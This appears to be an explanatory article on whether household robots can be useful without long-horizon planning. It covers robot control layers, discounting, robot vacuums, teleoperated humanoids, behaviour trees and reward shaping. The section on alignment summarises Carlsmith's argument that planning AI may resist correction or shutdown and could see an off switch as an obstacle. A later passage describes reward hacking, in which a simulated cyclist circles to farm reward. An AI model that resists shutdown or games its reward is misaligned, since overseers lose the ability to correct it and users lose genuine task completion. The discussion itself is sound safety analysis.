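# Can household robots be useful without long-horizon planning?

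## What counts as planning, and what counts as useful, in a household robot

A household robot is a machine that does physical work in a home, such as vacuuming, tidying, loading a dishwasher or folding laundry. The familiar kind is the robot vacuum cleaner, which does one job on one surface. Newer robots have arms and hands, and companies have begun testing them on ordinary chores. In *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, Shen and Du (2026) describe a wheeled humanoid in a model apartment in Wuhan. Asked to prepare breakfast, it picked up bread, heated chicken in a microwave and served the meal in under eight minutes. Its maker, GigaAI, had by then put a first batch of 100 into household testing. Most robots, however, still run a pre-programmed sequence, or a person steers them from a distance (teleoperation), as Parada noted in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings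 whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of a new set of robot models.

Whether a household robot has to plan in order to be useful depends heavily on what "plan" and "useful" mean. Roboticists use the word "planning" for picking the next plate off a table, while alignment researchers use it for the kind of thinking that could lead a machine to resist its owners. A robot can do one without the other, and this section starts with how the robot is built.

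### The layers of a robot

Engineers commonly build a household robot in three layers. The lowest is the motor controller, which receives target positions for the joints and drives the motors towards them. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes robots with very simple motor controllers. They receive targets 50 times a second and apply a correction that grows with the size of the error and with how fast the error is changing. They do no further trajectory planning and no collision detection.

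The middle layer is the skill policy, a learned rule that turns camera images and joint readings into movements for a short task, such as grasping a cup or pulling open a drawer. The planner, one layer up, chooses the order of steps and may be a program, a language model or a person. *PAIR* (2026), a study of robots in simulated smart homes, uses a vision-language model as its planner and runs it every five seconds. Each time, the model can issue a new subtask, let the current one continue, wait, end the episode or call a smart-home function.

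The word "planner" covers very different amounts of planning. Some planners predict the most likely next subtask from the current scene, without comparing possible futures. The planner in *τ0-VLA* (2026) does compare them, evaluating candidate decisions with a world model, a network that predicts what the scene will become. Systems also divide the work into layers differently. π0.5 uses one network for both the subtask and the movement, while *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) removes the learned middle layer and lets a frontier language model call a library of ready-made skills directly.

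Most current skill policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers make them by taking a neural network trained on images and text from the web and training it further to output robot movements. The network keeps much of what it learned from the web, so it may recognise a drying rack it has never handled. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent example. The model receives the current camera views, up to six earlier frames spaced a second apart, and an instruction such as "open the fridge door". It then predicts the next 50 movement steps, which is one second of motion for a robot running at 50 steps a second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps, and the model predicts again.

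Developers train these models mainly by imitation learning. People steer robots through tasks while a computer records the images, the joint positions and the movements. Training then adjusts the network to maximise the average of log π(a | o, ℓ) over the recordings, where π(a | o, ℓ) is the probability the network assigns to the recorded movements a, given the images o and instruction ℓ. This formula includes no score for finishing a chore and no prediction of where a movement will lead.

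People also supply much of the order in which the robot works. Black and colleagues had annotators label each stretch of a recording with its subtask ("pick up pillow", "adjust the blanket"), and had experts talk the robot through chores one spoken subtask at a time. A network trained on this data can put the steps in a sensible order because people had already worked out the order. However, Ai and colleagues also train π0.7 on failed attempts and on recordings of earlier models that had learned from rewards, so some of what it copies came from trial and error by machines.

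### Three horizons in one chore

Suppose a robot takes ten minutes to clear a table and put the dishes in a dishwasher. Roboticists call this a long-horizon task. The term describes the chore itself, which has many steps, with later ones depending on earlier ones. For example, the dishwasher door has to be open before a plate can go in. At 50 movement steps a second, the robot takes 30,000 movement steps in ten minutes.

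A robot's look-ahead, or how far ahead it looks when it acts, is a separate quantity. A policy like π0.7 produces one second of motion at a time and predicts again after 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, so it makes between 1,200 and 2,000 predictions before the table is clear. The network outputs movements and need not represent what they will cause, so even one second arguably overstates its look-ahead. An optional second network in π0.7 comes closer to foresight. It generates images of how the scene should look when the current subtask is done, and replaces them whenever the subtask changes or four seconds have passed. These images forecast an outcome, but only up to the end of the subtask.

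The goal horizon is how far into the future a system's intended outcomes extend. If the goal is to clear a table once, it ends when the table is clear, and the robot has still succeeded if a resident puts a mug back the next morning. If the goal is to keep the table clear from now on, the robot's movements in the first ten minutes may be identical, but the intended outcomes extend indefinitely. A system that reasoned about those outcomes could identify a flat battery, an untidy resident or an off switch as an obstacle.

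The three quantities vary independently. A robot might search through every possible loading order for the full ten minutes and have no goals beyond closing the door. Another might act from habit, one second at a time, in a chore that takes all afternoon. In robotics papers, "long-horizon" nearly always describes the chore, and much confusion in this subject comes from treating the term as evidence about the robot's look-ahead or its goals.

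### Rewards and discounting

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, gives the goal horizon a mathematical form. At each step the robot is in a state (where the plates are, where its arms are), takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. It might receive 1 for each plate that reaches the dishwasher and 0 otherwise. The goal is to make the total reward large, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

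G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent with γ near zero as short-sighted, while one with γ near one values distant rewards almost as much as near ones. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), so as a rule of thumb the agent takes about that many future steps into account, or 10 steps when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) interprets 1−γ more physically, as the chance that the process ends at any given step, for instance because the robot breaks down. Under this interpretation, a robot with γ = 0.99 values the future as if it expected to last 100 steps.

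Discounting reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, so with γ = 0.99, a little over a third of the total weight still lies beyond step 100. For this reason, *General Discounting versus Average Reward* gives the horizon for a factor of 0.95 as a range of about 10 to 20 steps. Half the weight falls within the first 14 or so, and the rule of thumb gives 20. A sharp cutoff is also possible, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes the case of an agent that gives no weight to anything after a fixed step. Alignment researchers call such an agent myopic when the limit is short.

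A horizon in steps means little until someone says how long a step lasts.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | If a step is 1/50 second | If a step is 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.2 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 2 seconds | about 8 minutes |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 20 seconds | about 83 minutes |

A system that chooses movements 50 times a second would need a discount factor of about 0.99997 to span a ten-minute chore, while one that chooses a subtask every five seconds would need only about 0.992. Splitting a robot's control into layers can therefore let it look minutes ahead in a small number of steps.

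Shortening the horizon also changes which action comes out best, sometimes in an unexpected direction. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which going left earns 10 at once, while going right earns 0, then 50, then −50. With a discount factor of γ, going right is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A very short-sighted agent goes left because it gives the delayed 50 too little weight, and a far-sighted one goes left because it counts the loss that follows. An agent in between goes right for the 50 and then incurs the loss. Looking further ahead can therefore make an agent more or less safe, depending on how far ahead it already looks.

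The discount factor γ is part of the agent's objective, so it measures the goal horizon. It affects look-ahead only indirectly. An agent with a low γ has no use for distant forecasts, while a high γ can make them useful even if the agent is unable to produce them. A VLA trained purely by imitation has no discount factor, so its goal horizon can't be measured this way.

### Why alignment researchers ask

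Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous concern systems that plan. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out one of the most careful versions. He argued that power will tend to be useful to a capable system planning toward almost any objective, because money, computing resources and freedom from interference help with nearly everything. If the system's objectives are flawed, it may work against the people trying to correct it. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5 percent, and raised his estimate to more than 10 percent a year later.

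The argument applies to systems with three properties together:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: it has objectives, uses a model of how the world works to choose the actions that should achieve them, and then carries those actions out.
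- *Strategic awareness*: its model of the world is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people, including what would happen if the system tried to prevent its own shutdown.

Neither planning nor skill is enough by itself to give a system strategic awareness. On Carlsmith's account, self-driving cars plan, but their model of the world covers only roads and traffic, which is far too narrow for strategic awareness. Agentic planning also doesn't require long-term objectives. A robot that compared different orders for loading a dishwasher and carried out the best one would be planning, even if the whole task took ten minutes. It would have little use for power that took a year to become useful.

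Housework is not on Carlsmith's list of power-conferring tasks, so a robot that only clears tables would probably fall outside his argument on the first condition alone. But household robots could still affect developers' incentives. Carlsmith expects people to build planning, strategically aware systems mainly because such systems are useful. If they turned out not to be uniquely useful, he writes, that would be "a substantial source of comfort". Physical labour is a very large part of what people want automated. If robots can do it without open-ended planning (working out new sequences of steps for goals nobody has shown them how to reach), demand for it gives developers no reason to build the systems he worries about.

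Carlsmith thinks people have a poor record of predicting that a machine will need some ability because humans use it for the same task. But he also warns that modules that don't plan strategically on their own can form a system that does. His example is an automated chief executive with separate modules for proposing plans, forecasting earnings and checking legality. A household robot is modular in the same way. Its top layer may be a general model trained on large amounts of internet text, and Carlsmith thinks this kind of training is poorly suited to keeping a system ignorant of its strategic situation. So even if a robot's skill policy looks only one second ahead, the robot as a whole may be able to plan further.

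### Three standards of usefulness

The lowest bar for usefulness is doing one fixed chore unattended, which robot vacuums meet. Interconnects' *Can robots be autonomous and unintelligent?* quotes the chief executive of Roomba maker iRobot as saying that "autonomy is not intelligence", and the essay doubts that anyone wants unlimited reasoning in a vacuum cleaner. Factory robots do harder jobs of the same kind. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes humanoids on Mercedes-Benz production lines that picked metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in assembly order, with 96 percent success. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials. Working unattended is the hard part, because a robot that fails once in 25 attempts still needs someone nearby. Even for this repetitive job, the developers paired the VLA with a separate reasoning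 model that tracked the workflow.

A more useful robot does a known list of chores, similar to those in its training, in a home where the rooms, the objects and the places where things belong are new to it. Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes absent from its training data, on jobs such as putting dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket. Most of these took two to five minutes. The scoring gave credit for each completed step, so putting half the dishes in the sink scored roughly 50 percent. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated homes, also gives partial credit. But a resident may value a half-cleared table much less than half as much as a cleared one, so the share of attempts that finish the whole chore matters as much as the average score.

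The most demanding standard is a robot that runs a household from vague requests. One request in the HomeBody demonstration was "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?", with the medicine out of sight. The robot found the right drawer from images it had stored while exploring the kitchen, fetched the medicine and handed it over. That is still a single errand with a clear end. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey of the field, names a proactive assistant adapted to the people it serves as the ultimate goal. Such an assistant would have to notice work nobody has mentioned and decide what can wait. Keeping a home in order has no final step, so the goal horizon lengthens as the robot's duties grow. Residents also disagree, change their minds and undo each other's tidying, and a robot that handles this well needs some model of how people will react to its actions.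 A general-purpose language model used as the planner may be able to predict both who will object to a moved mug and who might switch the robot off, although these are very different predictions.

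## What people want done at home and what robots there now do

### The chores people would hand over

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BEHAVIOR-1K*, asked 1,461 people in the United States what they wanted robots to do for them, to decide which chores to simulate for testing robots. The respondents worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. Each rated a batch of 50 activities from 1 to 10, and each of the 2,090 activities received 50 ratings. Respondents gave their highest ratings to tedious cleaning, such as scrubbing the bathroom floor and cleaning the bathtub, and their lowest to games. The 909 highest-rated activities, plus 91 from an older test, became the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark. The organisers of the BEHAVIOR Challenge picked 50 of these by hand, according to Stanford HAI's *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics*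 (2025).

Respondents' average ratings ranged from 1.9 to 9.3, so some people would hand over almost every task they were shown and others almost none. Before the main survey, the researchers tried replacing "robot" in the question with "assistant" or "automation" and found no significant difference in the answers. People were probably rating how much they wanted to be rid of a chore, regardless of who or what would do it.

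The ranking also depends on which activities Li and colleagues excluded beforehand. They removed those their simulator couldn't handle, including any that take more than a day (such as drying seeds overnight) or involve other people or live animals (such as asking for a raise). This excluded much of the work that would require planning far ahead or predicting how people will react, so the survey can't show that people don't want to delegate such work.

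The same filter excludes most personal care, such as helping someone dress or get out of bed. This matters for older and disabled people, who are also underrepresented in the survey. Only 5.74 percent of respondents reported a disability, and ages clustered between 30 and 40. Li and colleagues acknowledge that both groups are commonly expected to benefit from robots, and suggest surveying them separately. Their priorities could differ a lot from those of other respondents. Someone who can't bend down might rank picking things up from the floor above scrubbing it, and someone who relies on a robot to fetch medicine needs it to be far more reliable than someone who just wants it to clean the bath.

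Ray, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Automate This?*, looked for the reasons behind the ratings. They matched the activities to the American Time Use Survey, which records how long people spend on what they do each day, and to a follow-up in which people rate how they felt while doing it. They then compared rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of activities, and d is the difference between an activity's places in the two rankings. ρ is 1 when the two orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The wish for automation had a ρ of 0.03 with time spent, −0.36 with happiness, and 0.30 with pain. People wanted robots to take over unpleasant chores, regardless of how long they took.

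These correlations are modest, and the one for pain is barely significant at the usual 5 percent level. Ray and colleagues ran 42 such comparisons, covering seven measures in the whole sample and five subgroups. Six were significant, though chance alone would produce about two. The finding that time spent doesn't matter is more reliable, because no group showed a significant link.

Men ranked laundry much higher than women did as a job for robots, although men spend less time on it, so some requests may come from people who rarely do the chore. Respondents also didn't have to name a price, accept a camera in the bathroom or rescue a stuck robot. Although the ratings are decent evidence of which chores people dislike, they are weak evidence of which robots people would buy.

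Food and drink preparation takes up more of people's time than any other household activity, yet it ranked last among those activities as a job for robots. Cleaning up afterwards ranked high. Order and timing matter a great deal in cooking, since pasta keeps boiling while the cook looks for a colander, whereas a robot can start scrubbing a floor in any corner. So the chores people most want to hand over seem to need less planning than cooking, the one they would most like to keep.

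### Robot vacuums

The robot vacuum is the clearest case of a useful household robot that barely plans. iRobot's first Roomba, launched in 2002, drove until its bumper touched something, then turned and drove on. It had a few extra rules for following walls and spiralling over open floor, but it kept no map or record of where it had been.

A robot vacuum can clean a floor without planning its route because it can go over the same spots many times. Suppose its path is completely random, and each short stretch covers a fraction f of the room. The chance that a given spot is still dirty after n stretches is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−k), where k = nf is the total area swept divided by the area of the floor. The robot has missed about 37 percent of the floor when k = 1, 5 percent when k = 3, and 1 percent when k is about 4.6. Real vacuums aren't completely random, so these numbers are only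 a guide. Without a plan, the robot does several times the necessary work, but an owner who is out of the house hardly notices.

Around 2010, makers began to fit robot vacuums with lasers or cameras that let them build a map and track their position on it. A mapping vacuum can drive in parallel rows, cover the floor in little more than one pass and go straight to a particular room. This is planning, because the software compares routes before the robot drives them. But the map contains little besides walls, furniture and rooms, and the task ends when the floor is clean. The owner still decides when and where the robot works, and picks up the socks and cables first. Robot vacuums were already useful without maps, and mapping made them faster and easier to direct.

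Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says the combined market for cleaning and lawn-mowing robots is worth $10 billion and is expected to double within five years. Its review of what robots could do without human control in 2026 calls these machines ubiquitous despite their narrow abilities. Ray and colleagues cite earlier research which found that robot vacuums reduced the time people spent cleaning, and that men and children began to help once a Roomba arrived. Part of the benefit may come from people reorganising the work around the robot.

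### Humanoids with a person at the controls

Humanoids can attempt many more chores than a robot vacuum, but few work in homes. Barclays estimates that companies deployed about 15,000 humanoids in 2025, 90 percent of them in industrial settings, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*.

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, began a home cleaning service in the summer of 2026 with a pilot open to 1,000 households. Maxam (2026) reported in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* that the service was still open only to selected applicants in early December. The robots vacuum, wipe counters, unload dishwashers and take out the trash. Tau usually sends two robots to a home, and a person at a central location operates each one with help from AI. The service costs about $30 an hour. Each robot costs $50,000 to make, so it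 would have to work for nearly 1,700 hours at that rate to earn back its cost, not counting the operator's pay.

How much the AI contributes depends on the chore. Alexander Koch, Tau's chief executive, told CBS News that the robot "doesn't know where to vacuum" and that people mostly direct this. His cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl later said that it can already vacuum and mop without human help, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). The software may have improved between the two interviews, or the statements could both be true if the robot can push a vacuum cleaner on its own while a person chooses the room. When the robot makes beds or folds laundry, it copies a human pilot's motions, which sensors record, so the pilot also decides the order of the work.

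The MIT Technology Review reporter booked two visits, at first without revealing that they were a journalist. On the first visit, the robot had trouble with the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl said that heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The second visit went more smoothly, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. The report described the robots as thorough but slow.

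Two visits are a small sample of the couple of hundred cleanings Tau had done by then, but they are informative because a person was doing the planning. The operator could tell a dirty pan from a clean one and knew to wipe the counter before the floor. The visits went wrong because of stairs, overheated equipment and clumsy handling, and a better planner would not have fixed any of these problems.

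The Norwegian-American company 1X sells its humanoid robot, NEO, to households. In July, Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) gave the price as $20,000, or $499 a month, and said the first American homes were due to receive it at the end of the year. Operators would steer it at first because it could not yet work fully on its own. By late October NEO was on sale, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset still controlled it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Today an owner chooses the chore, and for anything complicated a 1X employee works out the steps and carries them out through the robot.

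Reports of NEO demonstrations indicate which abilities human operators supply. The New York Times' *How home humanoid robots are finally becoming a reality* describes an early visit in which the robot walked through the dining room and kitchen on its own, but a technician spoke for it and guided its hands with joysticks. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously when the Wall Street Journal later tried it. In July 2026 1X showed new hands with 25 independently controlled movements each, two fewer than a human hand. Finger sensors can detect that a grape is slipping, so the hand supports it from below instead of squeezing harder. However, 钟 (2026) noted in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* that engineers had pre-programmed some of the movements in the video and steered others remotely.

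钟 thinks 1X is deliberately selling a soft, capable body with human backup so that it can get into homes early and collect data there. Tau likewise trains its models on what its robots record during cleanings. Operators therefore provide training data as well as a stopgap, and today's prices are weak evidence of whether the service would pay for itself. Another San Francisco startup, Gatsby, charges a flat $150 for a humanoid to clean an apartment, according to Superhuman AI.

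People do seem to want the work done, even with a stranger looking through the robot's cameras. Tau has a waiting list, according to Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026). Koch also hopes to reach people who have rarely or never hired a cleaner, as he explained in Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco*. But as long as each robot needs its own operator, the service mostly moves the cleaner's work to another building. Koch expects to phase out the operators around 2028 or 2029. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that effective home cleaning by robots was another decade away.

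### Robots that work without an operator

Some service robots run for long periods without help. Dyna Robotics makes robots that fold towels and napkins for businesses. Epoch AI describes a 24-hour run in which one of Dyna's models folded more than 850 napkins with no human intervention and a 99.4 percent success rate. That is about one napkin every 100 seconds, with about five failures in a day. In a commercial laundry, Dyna's robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten clients over three months, and 99 percent passed the quality check.

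A 24-hour shift of folding napkins is a short task repeated hundreds of times, not a long-horizon task. A badly folded napkin does not affect the next one. The robot does not have to plan the order of its work, because the people who set up the job gave it one kind of item and one way to fold it. A family's laundry is much harder, with mixed fabrics, hidden sleeves, and separate stages for sorting, washing and drying. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), robotics academic Wai-keung Fung judged in October that no robot could yet reliably handle the whole process. He attributed much of the difficulty to cloth, which changes shape whenever someone picks it up.

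Hospitals have used robots for transport, which requires less physical skill. Epoch AI reports that Aethon's T3 robots travel between hospital floors autonomously, at under 3 kilometres an hour. A person or a dispatch system gives the robot a destination, and a program finds the route on a stored map. Epoch AI has no direct measurements of the robots' reliability, but infers from hospitals' continued use of them that they work well. Similarly, Uber Eats has used wheeled robots to deliver food in parts of Japan for nearly two years, though they do get stuck, occasionally in the middle of the road.

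Loki Robotics reports that its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, with people operating them remotely in many unusual situations. The wheeled humanoid R-noid packs orders and loads boxes in kitchens and warehouses, using a model from Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0.5 and π0.7. R-noid's maker had deployed fewer than 40 units across a dozen customers by June, according to Popa (2026), in *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids*.

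Ordinary housework is further behind. Epoch AI graded six household tasks on a five-step scale from early research to full commercial use. Folding laundry and tidying a bedroom got the middle grade, which means robots had done most of the task fairly reliably in controlled settings. Watering plants, cleaning a kitchen and taking out the trash were one step lower, and cooking got the lowest grade. Some of these grades may already be too low, since the laundry evidence came from π0.6, an older model than π0.7.

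Difficulty with planning could explain only some of these grades. A robot can fold shirts or put away toys in almost any order, while it has to follow a recipe in sequence and can't recover a burnt sauce. But taking out the trash has only a few steps, in an obvious order, and it still received a low grade. The robots that attempted it had not shown that they could close the bag. Watering a plant needs even less planning, and the robot in one demonstration poured water onto the leaves and the floor. Epoch AI names generalisation to new objects and rooms as the main bottleneck for household robots.

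### Where the planning comes from

The household robots people already use hardly plan, but people do planning for them. We therefore can't conclude from these machines that household robots don't need to plan.

| Robot | Who chooses the job and the order of work | What produces the movements |
|---|---|---|
| Early robot vacuum | The owner presses start, and the work has no set order | Fixed rules |
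| Mapping vacuum | The owner picks the rooms, and a program picks the route | A program |
| Tau's cleaning robots | Mostly a remote operator | AI for vacuuming and mopping, the operator for beds and laundry |
| 1X NEO | The owner picks the chore, and an operator directs complicated ones | AI for some tasks, an operator for the rest |
| Dyna's folding robots | The people who set up the job, in advance | A learned model |
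| Hospital transport robots | A person or dispatch system picks the destination, and a program picks the route | A program |

The people in the second column do very different amounts of work. Whoever sets up a towel-folding station plans once, and the robot can then repeat the job 200,000 times. A vacuum owner spends a few seconds choosing a room. Tau's operators are occupied for the whole visit. The towel-folding station and the vacuum save labour while the robot does almost no planning, so they are evidence that a robot's planning can be dispensable. Tau's service is not, because its human operators plan throughout the visit.

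The examples are also a biased sample, because companies first automated the jobs that simple control could handle: floors, towels and corridors. Their success shows that some useful work needs little planning, but not how much of the remaining housework is like that. Getting a kitchen ready for guests at seven, with the oven in use and half the plates dirty, takes more planning than crossing the same floor until it is clean.

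A teleoperator supplies eyesight, hand control, common sense and a plan all at once, and software that replaced the operator could fail because it lacked any one of these, so teleoperation doesn't prove that planning is the missing ability either. The NEO that walked by itself while a technician moved its hands seems to have lacked dexterity. Tau's robot can vacuum but needs someone to tell it where, which suggests that it can't choose its own work. The problem could also be reliability, since a robot that uses its hands well and chooses the right work on most attempts still needs someone nearby. Vargas (2026) writes in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's new hands still need reliable autonomy before they can take on everyday chores.

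A record of how operators spend their time would help distinguish these explanations. Better skill policies would save the most labour if operators mostly took over the robot's hands, while a better planner would save more if they mostly told the robot what to do next. The experts who talked π0.5 through chores during its training only told it what to do next.

The difference greatly affects cost. Suppose a robot could do each subtask reliably but needed a five-second instruction every two minutes. One person could in principle direct 24 robots, though somewhat fewer in practice because several would sometimes need instructions at once. An operator who has to move the robot's hands can run only one. If skill policies became reliable enough for robots to need only brief instructions, household robots could save most of the labour in housework even if a person still did nearly all of the planning.

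## How a long chore can be done by short-sighted decisions

When an operator gives a robot one brief instruction every two minutes, the robot has to act sensibly in between without any picture of the whole chore. The theory of how it can do this predates today's robots. Most of that theory is about where the foresight comes from when the robot looks only a moment ahead. Engineers or a training process may have supplied it beforehand.

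### Robots without plans

In the 1980s, most mobile robots sensed a room, updated a model of it, computed a plan and carried it out. Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT's AI laboratory, rejected this design in *Planning Is Just a Way of Avoiding Figuring Out What To Do Next* (1987). He thought plans help the people who design or watch a robot but are of no practical use to the robot.

Brooks started from a plan step such as "move from A to B". On the robots of the time, a second planner turned this step into a collision-free path, and some robots used a third to work out how to accelerate. At the bottom, an ordinary program converted the last command into motor signals without planning anything. The engineer chose where the planning ended and the ordinary program began. Brooks had already replaced "move from A to B" with a rule that pushed the robot towards B and other rules that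 steered it around obstacles. He expected engineers to keep replacing planners from the bottom up until none remained.

Brooks's best example is Herbert, a robot that wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) explains how it worked. A laser system found a can and drove the wheels until the arm faced the can, but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to move when sensors showed that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, and the arm pulled back once the hand had closed. An observer would see a four-step plan, although nothing in the robot represented the sequence. If someone put a can straight into Herbert's hand, the arm pulled back as usual, because none of its programs required the can to come from a desk.

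Brooks summed up the approach as "the world is its own best model". Herbert's chain of actions works because each step leaves a physical sign that triggers the next, and Brooks's group had to choose those signs carefully. He admitted that nobody could guarantee in advance that simple rules would combine into something useful, and he listed combining more than a dozen of them as an unsolved problem. He later co-founded iRobot, whose first Roomba cleaned floors in a similar way.

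*Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review, quotes Brooks's reply to critics who thought he opposed any internal model of the world. He said he rejected explicit goals inside the machine but accepted partial models of its surroundings. Herbert's program contained no goal, so nobody could tell from the program how far into the future the robot's goals reached.

### Behaviour trees

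Engineers now often organise such rules in a behaviour tree, a format that game programmers invented for computer-controlled characters. Iovino, Scukins and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, describe the standard version. At a fixed rate, the program sends a signal called a tick from the root of the tree down its branches. The tips of the branches are actions, such as grasping a plate, or conditions, such as whether a door is open. Each one reports success or failure, and an action can also report that it is still running. Two kinds of node do most of the work in between:

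- A *sequence* goes through its branches in order and moves on only when one succeeds.
- A *fallback* also goes through them in order, but stops at the first that succeeds.

A tree for loading one plate could first check whether the plate is already in the rack, and finish if it is. Otherwise it runs a sequence: make sure the dishwasher door is open, make sure the gripper holds the plate, put the plate in the rack. Each "make sure" is a fallback that checks a condition and runs a remedy if the condition fails. If a child shuts the door while the robot is reaching for the plate, the door condition fails on the next tick and the robot opens the door again, without having to predict what the child will do.

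The frequent ticks are essential because, as Iovino and colleagues point out, a robot that rechecks its conditions only after finishing an action can't respond to a fire alarm in the middle of one. But the branches still have to be put in the right order. A programmer usually does this by hand, though *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (2024) includes a tree that a planner produced by working backwards from the goal. The planner did this before the robot moved, and the tree stores the result.

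### Skills that fit together

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave skills an exact definition that researchers still use. They called a skill an option and gave it three parts:

- a start set I, the states in which the robot may begin the skill;
- a policy π, which chooses the movements while the skill runs;
- a stopping condition β, which gives the probability, from 0 to 1, that the skill ends in each state it reaches.

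For example, the start set of a skill for docking with a battery charger might be all the places from which the robot can see the charger. The policy drives the robot towards the charger, and the skill ends when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. The policy therefore does not have to work from the next room.

Two skills form a chain if the first always ends in the start set of the second. In Sutton and colleagues' definition of a sequence of options, the robot skips the second option if the first ends outside that set. If every neighbouring pair in a longer chain meets this condition, the robot can finish the chore while attending only to the current skill. A ten-minute chore of 30,000 movement steps may then need only a dozen choices between skills, which someone can write down in advance.

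Real skills often fit together badly. A robot may pick up a plate but hold it at an angle that is new to its loading skill. *MoMaStage* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system for robots that carry things around a home, makes a coarse check of whether skills fit together. It tracks which area the robot is in and what each of its two grippers holds. Before the robot moves, the system simulates how the proposed sequence would change these facts and rejects any step whose requirements aren't met, such as picking up a plate with a gripper that is already full.

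In simulation, a vision-language model wrote sequences of 12 to 20 steps. When it worked from a plain list of skills, at most 32 percent matched the correct sequence. With a map of which skills can follow which, plus the check and repairs, 96 to 100 percent matched. The replay is a kind of look-ahead, since it runs through the whole chore in advance, but it predicts only three things about the world.

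### Moving foresight into training

A robot that learns from rewards can also get its foresight during training. Suppose the only reward for loading a dishwasher comes when the door closes on a loaded rack. An agent that maximizes only its immediate reward has no reason to open the door, because opening it earns nothing. Rewarding progress can fix this, but it can also teach the robot the wrong behavior. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to add such rewards without changing which behavior is optimal.

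Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap. A household robot that earned a point for every plate it put in the dishwasher could similarly earn more points by taking plates out and putting them back.

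Ng and colleagues' solution gives every state s a number F(s), called its potential. When the robot moves from s to s′, the training program adds γF(s′) − F(s) to the ordinary reward, where γ is the discount factor. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

[γF(s₁) − F(s₀)] + γ[γF(s₂) − F(s₁)] + γ²[γF(s₃) − F(s₂)] + …

The γF(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γF(s₁) in the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way. Only −F(s₀) remains, provided that the potential is zero at the end of the task or discounting shrinks the last term to zero. Every policy that starts in s₀ loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change and riding in circles gains nothing. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other form of added reward can change which policy is best.

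The choice of F determines how far ahead the agent then has to look. Let V\*(s) be the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s if it acts optimally from then on. By definition, this equals the expected value of r + γV\*(s′) for the best available action, where r is the next reward. Subtracting V\*(s) from both sides gives

0 = max over actions of the expected value of [r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s)]

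When F = V\*, the expression in brackets is the new reward, so an optimal action earns 0 on average and every worse action earns less. An agent that maximises only its next reward will therefore act optimally through the whole chore.

The table shows this calculation for a single plate, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for closing the door once the plate is loaded.

| Situation | Action | Ordinary reward | Reward with F = V\* |
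|---|---|---|---|
| Door shut, plate on table (V\* = 0.81) | Open the door | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 |
| Door shut, plate on table | Wait | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081 |
| Door open, plate on table (V\* = 0.9) | Load the plate | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Door open, plate on table | Shut the door | 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 |
| Door open, plate loaded (V\* = 1) | Shut the door | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |

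In the ordinary reward column, opening the door is no better than waiting. In the last column, the right action wins at every step.

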